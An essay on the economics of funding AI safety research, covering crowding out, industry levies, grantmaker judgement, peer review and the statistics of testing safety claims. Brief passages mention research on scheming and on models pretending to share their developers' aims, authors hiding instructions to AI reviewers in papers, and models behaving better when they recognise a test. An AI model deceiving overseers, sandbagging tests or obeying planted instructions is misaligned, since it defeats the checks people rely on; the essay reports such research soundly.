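The 75% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of about 30 cents, so donations could plausibly fall by anywhere from 18 cents to $1.34 per dollar. Leaving out crime and legal charities lowers the estimate to 55 cents, and adding environmental ones raises it to $1.26. Congressional seniority also predicted grants rather weakly and in an unexpected direction, with charities receiving less when their state's Democratic members were more senior. Three statistical methods gave almost the same result, which is somewhat reassuring. Most earlier studies found little crowding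 out, and Aldashev and colleagues cite a study of 125 relief and development organisations that found none. The hurricane problem could explain part of the difference.

The study's sample contains no research organisations, and safety research groups raise money differently. Whereas a food bank sends letters to thousands of people who know nothing about its grants, a safety group applies to a handful of foundations whose staff read its accounts. A foundation that sees a large government grant there may well decide that the group no longer needs its help. Donors' own reactions, which hardly mattered in the study, could therefore be the main cause of crowding out in AI safety.

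The loss to the field would be smaller than the loss to the group. Andreoni and Payne measured the effect on the charity that gets the grant, but if a foundation moves £200,000 from that group to another safety group, the field loses nothing. Researchers also have more time for research when their group stops writing applications. A government grant may even attract donors who take it as a sign of quality. Andreoni and Payne suggest this as a possible reason for the slight rise in giving they found after allowing for reduced fundraising.

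The right policy depends on why charities lose donations after receiving a grant. If they lose them because they stop asking, a government can require them to match part of the grant with new donations. If donors have decided to give less, such a rule would only punish the charity. Aldashev and colleagues warn that matching also makes managers spend more time raising money and less on the mission, which may lead motivated people to leave. That seems a serious drawback for a small research group whose director does most of the science.

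### Proposals for raising and dividing the money

Several economists and AI policy researchers have proposed ways to make the AI industry pay for safety research. The proposals differ most in who would judge the research.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who judges the research |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic matching | AI developers, through a compulsory fee and voluntary gifts | The developers, guided by a survey of experts on risk |
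| Levy on AI chips | Buyers of chips | Anyone the government appoints |
| Fee on deals between AI companies | Companies that share resources | The regulator that arranges the deals |
| Compulsory share of computing power | The developer's customers or its research on stronger models | The developer |

#### Quadratic matching

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer for disasters too large for any private insurer. Developers of the most powerful models would have to pay a fee for each training run, and the government would use some of the revenue to match their gifts to safety research. Under quadratic matching, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

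*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If one company gives $1 million, the government adds nothing, but if four companies give $250,000 each, it adds $3 million, for a total of $4 million. The matching formula favors projects that several companies want because each company is tempted to let the others pay for them.

Suppose four companies would each spend $100,000 on a project if they were the only funder, and each company's benefit grows with the square root of total spending. Without matching, the four together will still give only $100,000, because any further dollar is worth less than a dollar to each of them. With quadratic matching, each gives $100,000 and the total reaches $1.6 million.

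That is also the efficient amount for the four companies together. If company *i* gives a little more, the project's total rises by (√*c*₁ + … + √*c*ₙ) ÷ √*c*ᵢ for each extra dollar. The company stops increasing its contribution when one more dollar of total funding benefits it by √*c*ᵢ ÷ (√*c*₁ + … + √*c*ₙ). These fractions add up to 1 across the companies, so at that point another dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to all of them combined.

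The formula counts only benefits to the companies, but safety research mainly benefits everyone else. Trout would address this by basing the fee on how likely experts think a disaster is. Research that lowers their estimate would lower the fee, so companies would have a financial reason to support it. Trout therefore thinks projects would need little vetting.

Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, the experts, including the developers, would state their own estimates and predict what the others will say. They would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 15% of the group to choose an answer and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. Anyone who expects most of the others to be honest does best by answering honestly. To stop a developer from understating its own risk, the government could ignore its answer when setting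 that developer's fee. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but nobody can check whether their beliefs about a future catastrophe are correct.

The scheme would also discourage some valuable research. If a study found a danger that nobody had noticed, the experts would raise their estimates and every company's fee would go up. A company might pay for a study that embarrasses a rival, but it would have little reason to look for faults that all models share. The government would need to fund that work separately and find its own experts to judge it.

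Quadratic matching is also easy to exploit. Two companies that each planned to spend $1 million on their own project could instead each give half of it to the other's project. Each project would then receive $2 million, half of it from the government. A company that disguised a $1 million gift to its own project as ten gifts of $100,000 from different donors would get $10 million for the project. Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against both tricks. Fake donors are easy to spot in AI because there are few large developers, but that also makes it easy for developers to agree secretly to fund each other's projects.

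#### A levy on chips or training runs

A simpler plan would tax the chips used to train and run AI models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether such a tax should pay for safety research. Chips are expensive and easy to count, so a government could collect the tax without examining what anyone does with them. The tax would also fall on harmless uses such as weather forecasting.

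Trout's fee is better targeted because it would apply only to large training runs. It would rise with effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the calculations would therefore pay the same fee. A government agency would have to estimate training efficiency, which is much harder than counting chips.

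A flat levy also gives developers no reason to be careful. Trout makes this criticism of American nuclear power, where operators paid a fee based on the maximum output of each plant. The fee could affect how large a plant they built, but not how safely they ran it. Similarly, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same tax on the same number of chips.

Of these proposals, a chip levy comes closest to the tax in the central model, because it falls on the industry that competes with nonprofits for researchers. But the AI industry is so much larger than the safety field that a levy would change the field's funding far more than industry pay. A 1% levy on $100 billion worth of chips would raise $1 billion, roughly what the broad field received in 2026. In the model, doubling the field's funding while barely affecting pay at AI companies attracts unmotivated people.

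A larger levy could affect pay more. In the small-field version of the model, where business income is fixed at 1.1, a tax has to take more than 9% of that income before motivated people have the advantage. Even if a 9% chip levy reduced incomes by 9%, it would raise $9 billion from the same chips, far more than safety researchers could use, so the government would have to spend most of it on something else. Companies might also respond to more expensive chips by hiring more researchers to save computing power, which would raise pay instead.

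A levy raises money without determining who should receive it. The government could give the revenue to a body like the UK AI Security Institute, but that body would face all the same problems of judgement as private foundations, with much more money to spend.

#### A fee on cooperation

The regulator Kapelko proposes would bring AI companies together to share data and computing power, and would charge a fee for each deal. The fee would equal the harm the deal is likely to do by speeding up the AI race. Companies would join voluntarily, because finding a partner and writing a contract without help would cost them more. A company that met a partner through the regulator and then dealt with that partner directly could lose access to future deals.

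A fee high enough to cover the expected harm may be too high for anyone to pay. Suppose a deal is worth $100 million to two companies but raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the regulator should charge $1 billion, and the companies will abandon the deal. That is the right outcome for a dangerous deal, but it raises no money for research. The regulator could raise money only from deals whose benefits exceed the expected harm.

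The regulator would also have to avoid funding research that advances capabilities, and Kapelko's benchmark correlations would help little with this. Unlike the companies in Trout's scheme, it would have no stake in the results, so its judgement would depend on the quality of its staff.

#### A share of computing power

Gan models the allocation of computing power instead of money. In the model, a regulator makes a leading AI developer use more of its chips for safety research, and Gan asks whether the developer should make room by cutting service to customers or capability research, which aims to build stronger models. At the start, capability research uses 50% of the computing power, customers use 45%, and safety research uses 5%. With that split, the developer's models go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months.

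Taking chips from capability research delays each new level of capability, while taking them from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but it also prolongs the danger at the current one. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it is finished.

The less harmful choice depends on what happens to those chips afterwards. In Gan's main scenario, customers should give up computing power if they will eventually get more than 63.5% of the total, because delay then hurts them a great deal. Their share rises to 95% if all the released chips can serve customers, but stays at 45% if none can, in which case capability research should give up some chips too. The answer also depends on the developer's starting position. Gan reports that one leading developer spent at least 73% of its computing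 budget on things other than paying customers. With that much going to research, a cut causes less delay, so taking chips from capability research would be less harmful in either case.

Gan models a case in which customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Safety research gets relatively more of the chips early on because early work reduces every later risk. A 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. The starting risks and the rate at which computing power produces safety knowledge are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the model rather than measure how much safer the world would be.

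A regulator could check this rule more easily than most research, since cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. But Gan acknowledges that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and some work is both. A developer could move a team from one budget to the other without changing the team's work. It could also meet its quota by running thousands of useless experiments, because the quota uses computing power as a proxy for research.

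Computing power promised for research also requires people who can use it well. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning systems more capable than people. It later disbanded the team responsible for that work. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out how much of the promised computing power the team received, but would need to understand the research to judge whether the experiments were worth running.

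## How donors choose without seeing results

A private donor can only decide whether to give, how much, and to whom, and cannot tax the jobs that compete with nonprofit work. In the basic model, donors make little use of these choices because they give for the "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself. Aldashev and colleagues also analyze the case where donors care who runs the nonprofits.

### Donations that respond to performance

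In this extension, only motivated business owners donate, and they give a larger share of their income when more of the nonprofit managers are motivated. For example, if they would give half their income when every manager is motivated, they would give a quarter when half the managers are motivated and nothing when none are.

A sector run entirely by unmotivated people would get no money, so the low-performance equilibrium disappears. With *A* at 0.9 and *α* at 0.5, the sector could previously settle in either equilibrium, but now only the high-performance one remains.

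Unmotivated people return when business is more productive. In the example, they start to enter once *A* passes 0.913. Each nonprofit's budget then stays at 1, the level at which both types value the job equally. The share of the population running nonprofits is *N* = 1 − *A*², and motivated managers make up

*M* = 1/4 − √(1/16 − *N*² ÷ *δ*)

of the population, where *δ* is the share of income that owners would give to a wholly motivated sector.

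| Productivity *A* | Share of population running nonprofits | Motivated share of managers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17% | 100% | 0.17 |
| 0.93 | 14% | 66% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 43% | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 4% | 16% | 0.01 |

When *A* is 0.95, output is 0.04, which is better than the zero donors would get if they ignored performance. But most managers are unmotivated, and their share grows when donors are more generous. If owners were willing to give all their income, instead of half, to a sector whose managers were all motivated, the motivated share of managers would fall from 43% to 20%. Total donations would stay the same, because the prospect of more money would attract unmotivated people until donors became suspicious enough to hold budgets at 1.

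These donors know how many managers are motivated, but not which ones. If donors instead mistake some unmotivated managers for motivated ones, then with *A* at 0.95, misjudging about 39% of the unmotivated managers is enough to bring back a sector in which every manager is unmotivated and output is zero. That error rate seems plausible when donors have no test results and must judge motives from conversation and reputation.

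Responsive donors also cannot make up for a very attractive outside option. In the small-field version of the model, with business income fixed at 1.1, unmotivated people enter before motivated ones do. Donors who noticed this would stop giving, which would save their money but get them no research.

*Impure Prosocial Motivation in Charity Provision* presents a more optimistic view of donors' judgement. It argues that donors who are free to choose can direct money to efficient charities even when nobody can verify results, whereas a government has to base its grants on what it can verify. A government might therefore get more from each dollar by subsidising private donations than by making grants itself. Donors can act on hunches, but this helps only if the hunches are good, which depends on who has them and how they form them.

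### How the main funders decide

Coefficient Giving, which planned to give about $1 billion in 2026, relies on its programme staff to choose grants. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, explains how staff handled one open call. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Promising applicants then described their research plans, organisation, timeline and budget. For a small grant, this description and a short video call would usually be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, and new organisations faced a higher bar. Staff hoped to decide within about two months.

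Staff were judging plans and people, since there was no research to look at yet. But a project would typically last six months to two years, and researchers who wanted to continue would then need more money. At that point, staff could look at what the first grant had produced.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which published $64 million of recommendations for 2026, asks outside recommenders to compare applicants. One recommender wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* after taking part in three rounds. Despite working well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025, the recommender could not seriously investigate every promising application and concluded that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Another recommender told a policy group that they had mostly deferred to people in Washington.

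Recommenders also guess what other funders will do. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* gave training programmes low priority, partly because other people often favour them. This is sensible for one recommender, but if they all reasoned this way, nobody would support training.

Manifund gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own grant budgets. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) puts these budgets at $50,000 to $400,000 each. In late 2023, four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues to study how structure forms inside a model during training. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The team later founded a research organisation called Timaeus.

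The grant was meant to establish whether the approach was worth pursuing. Richardson concluded that it was, citing the group's papers, conference, and talks at leading AI companies. But Richardson worked for Manifund, which was then raising money for the regranting programme, and admitted to being poorly placed to judge the approach and to relying partly on the opinions of respected researchers. This later assessment therefore depended heavily on reputation, much as the original decision had.

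Another regrant was easier to check. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave $9,000. The survey came out in December 2024, but the polished version for policymakers, which the larger budget was supposed to cover, did not. The survey's value was harder to judge, and one of the regrantors who paid for it thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

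Without a list of the OpenAI Foundation's grants, outsiders cannot make even these limited checks on its estimated $250 million for 2026. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* said that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might also soon have much more to donate, and called this a good reason to develop more projects for them to support.

### What gets funded

Funders' knowledge affects which subjects they support. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call and said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked eight as favourites and set a high standard for funding three others: more transparent kinds of model, entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI.

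A high bar for conceptual work is understandable, because such work is so hard to review. But if the largest outside funder avoids it and AI companies also neglect it, the field will end up with more of the research that is easy to judge.

To find out which research AI companies were already doing, Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). The table roughly matches some of their categories with the nearest topics in the 2025 call.

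| Area | Share of company papers | Treatment in the 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | One related topic, not a favourite |
| Interpretability | 24% | Several topics, one of them a favourite |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Two favourites |
| Safety by design | 3% | High bar for the nearest topic |
| Deliberately creating misaligned models to study them | 1% | Two favourites |
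| Controlling AI systems that may be hostile | 0% | A favourite |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0% | No topic of its own |

The companies most often study training on human feedback, which is also one of the most profitable subjects. Researchers first developed this training as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. They expected companies to have little reason to do much more work on safety by design, deliberately misaligned models, or interactions between AI systems.

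The call gave priority to some of this neglected work, including experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, so it did more than duplicate the companies' research. But it left gaps in research on designing systems to be safe and on how systems interact, which a funder with different evaluators might have noticed.

The count leaves out unpublished research, and a company may keep some safety work secret for good reasons. It also ends in mid-2024, so the companies' priorities may have changed since. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each area was, and companies could be neglecting an area because it is unpromising.

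Donors can also go too far in seeking neglected work. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* warns that if donors pay only for projects that would otherwise collapse, organisations have a reason to put their best projects at risk. An organisation that saves money to protect its most important work would then find it harder to get a grant.

Different funders can fill some of the gaps. The same recommender values mathematical theories of how goal-directed systems behave and other research outside the main approaches, all of which would have faced the high bar in the 2025 call. Two funders with different tastes therefore protect the field better than two with the same taste, even if neither can prove its taste is right.

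### The case for trusted insiders

Hubinger, whose reputation as a respected researcher any donor could check, had worked with Hoogland before giving him a grant. He could therefore judge Hoogland's ability better than a stranger reading a proposal.

Local knowledge of this kind is especially useful to small donors, because larger funders have usually taken the obvious opportunities. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are excellent. If established funders support 40 proposals, including 16 of the excellent ones, only 4 of the remaining 60 are excellent. A newcomer who picks one of these 60 at random has about a 7% chance of choosing an excellent one, compared with 20% from the original 100. Someone who knows why the other funders overlooked a particular project can do much better.

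For the same reason, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* recommends unconditional grants to people the donor already knows to be good, partly as a reward for past work. Constantly justifying a project takes time and pushes researchers towards work that is easy to explain. Its author's own blog depends on this kind of support. In the central model, unconditional money attracts unmotivated managers, but donors in that model know nothing about the people they support. The advice makes sense for a donor who knows the recipient well, though it would be risky as a rule for distributing a billion dollars.

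In one online debate about government funding, an alignment researcher argued that early funders understood the problem well enough to choose useful projects. The researcher warned that large sums from people who didn't understand it would fill the field with weak researchers, who would then set its standards and train its newcomers. Nobody would then be able to find the good work among the rest. Others replied that existing funders also judge by superficial signs, and that universities support plenty of specialised research that politicians don't understand. The researcher's argument applies equally to uninformed private money, so it is a stronger argument for informed judges than against government funding.

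### The case against relying on them

The insiders whom donors trust often rely on one another's opinions, so those opinions can be less independent than they look. After the first grants, Hoogland's team received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland believes that public support from Manifund's regrantors helped to secure it. If the later funders relied on the regrantors, and some of the regrantors relied on Hubinger, then one person's judgement influenced much of the funding. That judgement may well have been right, but the number of funders would not be strong evidence that it was.

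Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 20% chance of persuading any one funder. If five funders decide independently, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of persuading at least one. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance stays at 20%. Independent funders also make it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project, so adding more is not always better. But more than half of expected donations come from Coefficient Giving, so correlated mistakes seem the bigger danger for most research.

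After several funders turned down an AI policy group, its head looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions and found none who seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. He also complained that the rejection letters contained no scores and barely explained the decisions. He had an obvious stake in the matter, and experience at a traditional foundation might not help anyone judge interpretability research. But applicants can't correct a reviewer's mistake if they don't know why their proposal failed.

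His remedy was a written scoring sheet that gives points for each criterion. Reviewers could overrule the total if they explained why. One grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for the points, for example by scheduling pointless meetings with congressional staff. The Long-Term Future Fund had already tried a simpler system, in which reviewers gave each application a single score between −5 and +5, but a single score doesn't show what reviewers like about a proposal.

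A scoring sheet would probably help reviewers judge budgets, management and timetables. It would help less with a theory of deception, because a reviewer who rates the theory's importance 7 out of 10 is still guessing. Funders would do better to write down what a grant should achieve and how likely that is, then compare the prediction with what happened. Longview Philanthropy says it includes such predictions when it recommends grants to donors. Over many grants, a funder could learn whether projects it gave an 80% chance of success succeeded more often than those it gave 40%.

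### Donors with a stake in the industry

Many of the people who can judge AI safety research well have worked at an AI company, and much of the money comes from people whose wealth depends on the industry. An employee with valuable shares, for example, may understand the risks better than any professional grantmaker, but may also lose money if the research leads to strict regulation.

If a foundation owns part of a company, research that disproves the company's safety claims could reduce the foundation's wealth. Researchers may guess that such work would be unwelcome and propose something else, even if the foundation has never rejected a proposal for this reason, and outsiders would not see the applications that were never submitted.

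Donors can reduce the problem by letting someone else choose the projects, as OpenAI did when it gave money to the Alignment Project. They can also sell their shares or give them away, as Coefficient Giving does by default with its own. But a donor who lets others choose may be unable to use what she knows, and selling shares in a growing company may leave less to give. Still, independence matters a good deal for research that checks a company's own claims, because people will have little reason to believe a favourable result without it.

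### Whether reviewers can predict success

Nobody appears to have tested on a large scale how well AI safety funders predict the success of their grants. The best evidence comes from American medical research. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. Better scores were still associated with better results after Li and Agha controlled for the researchers' past publications, earlier grants and institutions, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals themselves.

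In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Among the 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores did little to separate the more productive projects from the less productive ones. The two findings are compatible if reviewers can recognise a weak proposal but can't rank the good ones. A funder with money for only one application in ten has to make those finer distinctions.

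*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) describes a study in which 43 reviewers evaluated 25 applications. Reviewers who read the same application did not agree on its quality, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which reviewers read it. All three studies concern medicine, where reviewers share far more established knowledge than in AI safety. Two also measure success mainly through publications and citations.

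Reviewers with only modest skill can still help a funder who is selective. Suppose the correlation between reviewers' scores and the true value of projects is 0.3, and both follow bell curves. The top-scoring tenth of proposals will then be about 0.53 standard deviations better than average. If the funder gets more money and accepts the top half, that advantage falls to 0.24. A surge of donations therefore makes the same reviewers less useful, even if the applicants are as good as before.

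A funder that doubts its ranking of proposals could reject the clearly weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery. This would save reviewers' time and give unusual projects a fair chance. It would also create two comparable groups, because only chance would decide which of the remaining proposals were funded. The funder could compare the groups over several years to learn what its grants had changed, if it had a reasonable way to measure the results.

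### AI-written proposals

Reviewers with little time often treat a clear, well-organised proposal as a sign of a capable researcher. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) argues that this sign is becoming less reliable because language models can now write competitive proposals. He expects applicants to compete on polish for as long as reviewers reward it.

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could make a polished proposal a poor guide to an applicant's strength. Suppose a quarter of applicants are strong. Without AI, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones write a polished proposal, so a polished proposal has a 57% chance of coming from a strong applicant. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 26%, barely above the 25% chance of picking a strong applicant at random.

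Müller argues from almost forty years of applying for and reviewing mainly European grants, and offers no new data. He points out that applicants could already pay consultants to polish their proposals before AI. Some consultants advertise a 65% success rate in one European programme, about three times the average, though they may also choose stronger clients. AI could make competition fairer by giving everyone a cheap version of the same help, which would particularly benefit researchers who are not writing in their first language. But it could also make proposals more alike and favour ideas that resemble earlier ones.

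He also describes a shortage of qualified reviewers. In a specialised field, the people who understand a proposal have often worked with the applicant, so conflict-of-interest rules exclude them. Their replacements know less and rely more on presentation. AI safety funders have mostly done the opposite and let people who know the applicants decide. If written proposals become useless as evidence, funders will probably depend even more on personal contacts and track records, making it harder for newcomers to get funded. A short paid trial would be fairer. A funder could give twenty unknown researchers $10,000 each for a small piece of work and base larger grants on what they produce, although AI could do some of that work too.

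### Raising money or moving it

Time spent on fundraising can bring new money to a cause, or it can take money from another group that works on the same problem. Jaag (2026), in *Competition with a Common Purpose*, separates these effects. He considers two nonprofits that are equally good at turning money into results. The lift of a fundraising activity is half the change in their combined funding. Its shift is half the change in the difference between them. If *ρ* is the value a group places on a dollar's worth of work by the other group, compared with its own, then the activity is worth

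(1 + *ρ*) × lift + (1 − *ρ*) × shift

to the group that pays for it.

Suppose there are two AI safety groups, and one has $1,000 to spend on fundraising. It can hold a public talk about the dangers of AI, which will bring new donors to both groups, or print a brochure that explains why it is better than the other group.

| | Public talk | Brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in its own funding | +$3,000 | +$5,000 |
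| Change in the other group's funding | +$3,000 | −$4,000 |
| Lift | $3,000 | $500 |
| Shift | $0 | $4,500 |
| Value to the group if *ρ* is 0.1 | $3,300 | $4,600 |
| Value to the group if *ρ* is 0.5 | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| New money for the cause | $6,000 | $1,000 |

The brochure brings in only as much new money as it costs, so the cause gains nothing from it. A group that cares little about the other group's work will print the brochure anyway, while one that values that work at more than about 29% of its own will hold the talk instead.

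Limiting all fundraising would not solve this problem. A fee of $1,000 on each activity would still leave the brochure $1,300 ahead for the group with a *ρ* of 0.1. The fee might also discourage the group from holding a talk at some other time. Jaag recommends changing the relative rewards instead, for example by having a foundation pay for shared campaigns.

Moving money to a better group can be useful, so a brochure that helps donors find the more productive of two laboratories may be more useful than a talk. But donors who cannot verify research cannot check the brochure's claims, and a weak laboratory can make the same claims just as easily. Jaag shows that even groups with identical aims will try to take each other's money if they also value their own survival, independence or reputation, as the head of a laboratory might.

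Most applications to AI safety funders probably move money between groups without increasing the total. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a fixed amount for a round, a grant to one group leaves less for the others. If every applicant spends an extra week improving its proposal, the fund still gives out the same amount, and the field loses many weeks of research. Approaching AI company employees who have never donated is more likely to increase total funding. A researcher who explains the field to them could bring in money that no safety group would otherwise have received, though some of it may go to groups other than her own.

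## Checking by peers and independent reviewers

A donor who cannot check a laboratory's claims could pay someone else to check them. Aldashev and colleagues advise aid donors to tighten controls when they give more through nonprofits, for example by restricting what managers can spend on themselves. Economists would call money and accountability complements here, because each does more good when there is more of the other.

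### How much checking extra money needs

A small addition to the earlier example, where *A* is 0.9 and owners give away 10% of their income, gives a rough idea of how much checking is enough. Let someone inspect the nonprofits and catch each unmotivated manager with probability *p*, in which case she loses her whole budget. A nonprofit then appeals to her as much as a business only if its budget is *y* ÷ (1 − *p*). A motivated manager values that budget at its square root, so she still prefers the nonprofit as long as business income is below

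1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

Without inspections the limit is 1, as before. If inspectors catch 20% of unmotivated managers, the limit rises to 1.25, and the sector can take much more outside money before unmotivated people take over.

| Chance of catching an unmotivated manager | Outside money before the takeover | Total output at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
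| 20% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Inspections do not increase output when outside money is 0.05. When it is 0.40, they raise output from zero to about 0.42 if inspectors catch more than 12% of unmotivated managers. These figures exclude the cost of the inspections.

Inspectors also wrongly condemn some motivated managers. If they do so with probability *w*, the limit on business income becomes (1 − *w*)² ÷ (1 − *p*). When *w* and *p* are both 20%, the limit is 0.8, which is lower than with no inspections, and unmotivated people would run every nonprofit in the example even without outside money. Random punishment discourages motivated managers more than unmotivated ones because a larger budget does less to compensate them for the risk. When *p* is 20%, inspections help only if *w* is below about 11%.

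An inspector should be able to meet that standard when testing a backdoor detector, but may well fail to when judging theories about future AI systems. A funder that stops funding groups after unreliable reviews could therefore damage theoretical research.

### When nonprofits check one another

Aldashev and colleagues list peer monitoring among the possible remedies in both their 2016 draft and their 2018 article. They write that nonprofits that monitor one another can, under some conditions, eliminate the low-performance equilibrium. Peer monitoring is attractive for AI safety because an interpretability researcher can spot a weak experiment much faster than most foundation staff can.

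But peer checking may not be enough if only motivated managers do it. In the example with outside money of 0.40, motivated managers who catch 20% of offenders could keep the sector in the high-performance equilibrium. If unmotivated people already ran every nonprofit, however, nobody would check them and they would stay. To rule out that outcome, unmotivated managers would need a selfish reason to check their peers too. A funder could offer them part of any grant they help to recover, but this would also encourage false accusations.

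Even motivated managers may leave the checking to others. Suppose fifty groups have $1 million each, and checking a peer costs a group $20,000 and has a 10% chance of exposing waste. If it does, the funder divides the wasteful group's money among the other 49. The check frees $100,000 for better work on average, but the group that paid for it can expect only about $2,000 of that. A funder who wants peer monitoring will probably have to pay for it.

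Checking can be useful even when the checker learns little. Aldashev and colleagues cite a suggestion that evaluating aid projects makes misuse harder simply because managers know someone will look. Expecting a check could plausibly stop a researcher from padding expenses, but it is much less likely to stop one from pursuing a useless theory they sincerely believe in.

*The Dark Side of Transparency* (Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier, 2023) describes another drawback. In its model, every founder cares about a mission but hires local workers who care only about money. The workers misuse a share 1 − *m* of the funds, where *m* is how closely the founder monitors them. Monitoring costs more for some missions than for others.

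Suppose two groups each have a budget of 1, and each founder chooses the level of monitoring that gets the most money to the mission. In the first group, full monitoring costs 0.1, so the founder pays for all of it and 0.9 reaches the mission. In the second, full monitoring costs 0.6, so the founder pays for 83% of it. That costs 0.5, the workers misuse a sixth of the rest, and about 0.42 reaches the mission. A donor who sees both figures will choose the first group unless the second group's mission seems more than twice as important.

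When donors can see how much money each nonprofit loses, all the nonprofits have a reason to monitor more closely. But those with high monitoring costs lose donations to the others, and some drop out, leaving donors with fewer causes to choose from. Aldashev and colleagues find that donors can end up worse off when monitoring costs differ by a moderate amount. They mention critics who say that large foundations' demands for accountability have favoured vaccination campaigns over causes like women's empowerment, where results are harder to measure.

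The model leaves out differences in motivation, so the problem it describes is not the central one, but the risk it describes still applies to AI safety. If a funder required every grantee to show independently checked results, theorists would struggle to comply, and the funder would gradually stop funding theory without ever deciding to.

### How safety researchers check one another now

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about advanced AI built their own system for training, funding and publishing outside universities. Transformer is an online publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is part of the network it criticises.

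Researchers often post their work on a preprint server, or on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Others reply within days, often in detail, and anyone can read the discussion for free. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

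Conference review also has serious faults. Reviewers do difficult work without pay, and some now use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, a leading conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions to the AI in their papers. Conference reviewers usually read a paper without repeating its experiments, so moving safety research to conferences would bring in more critics but not replication.

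The field's own review system has different weaknesses. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability misguided and blamed the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Whether or not he is right about the research, a field can easily put too much money and effort into one idea when a few people's enthusiasm guides both funding and training.

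Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language fifty years ago. People who expect a behaviour may read too much into ambiguous evidence, and most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors. These critics want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

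Safety researchers, their funders and employees of AI companies often share offices, friends and partners in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. These ties help them notice poor work but make them less willing to report it. For example, if a researcher's friend notices 40% of serious faults but reports only a quarter of those, she reports 10% of the total. A stranger who notices only 15% but reports them all would report more. A funder could ask insiders where a result is most likely to be wrong, then pay outsiders to test it.

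Commercial pressure inside the companies affects which results get published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Two unnamed sources cannot establish how common this is, but their accounts are a good reason for independent groups to repeat the companies' published tests.

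### A proposal for stricter standards

Safety claims need more checking than most because they are often claims that something will not happen. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

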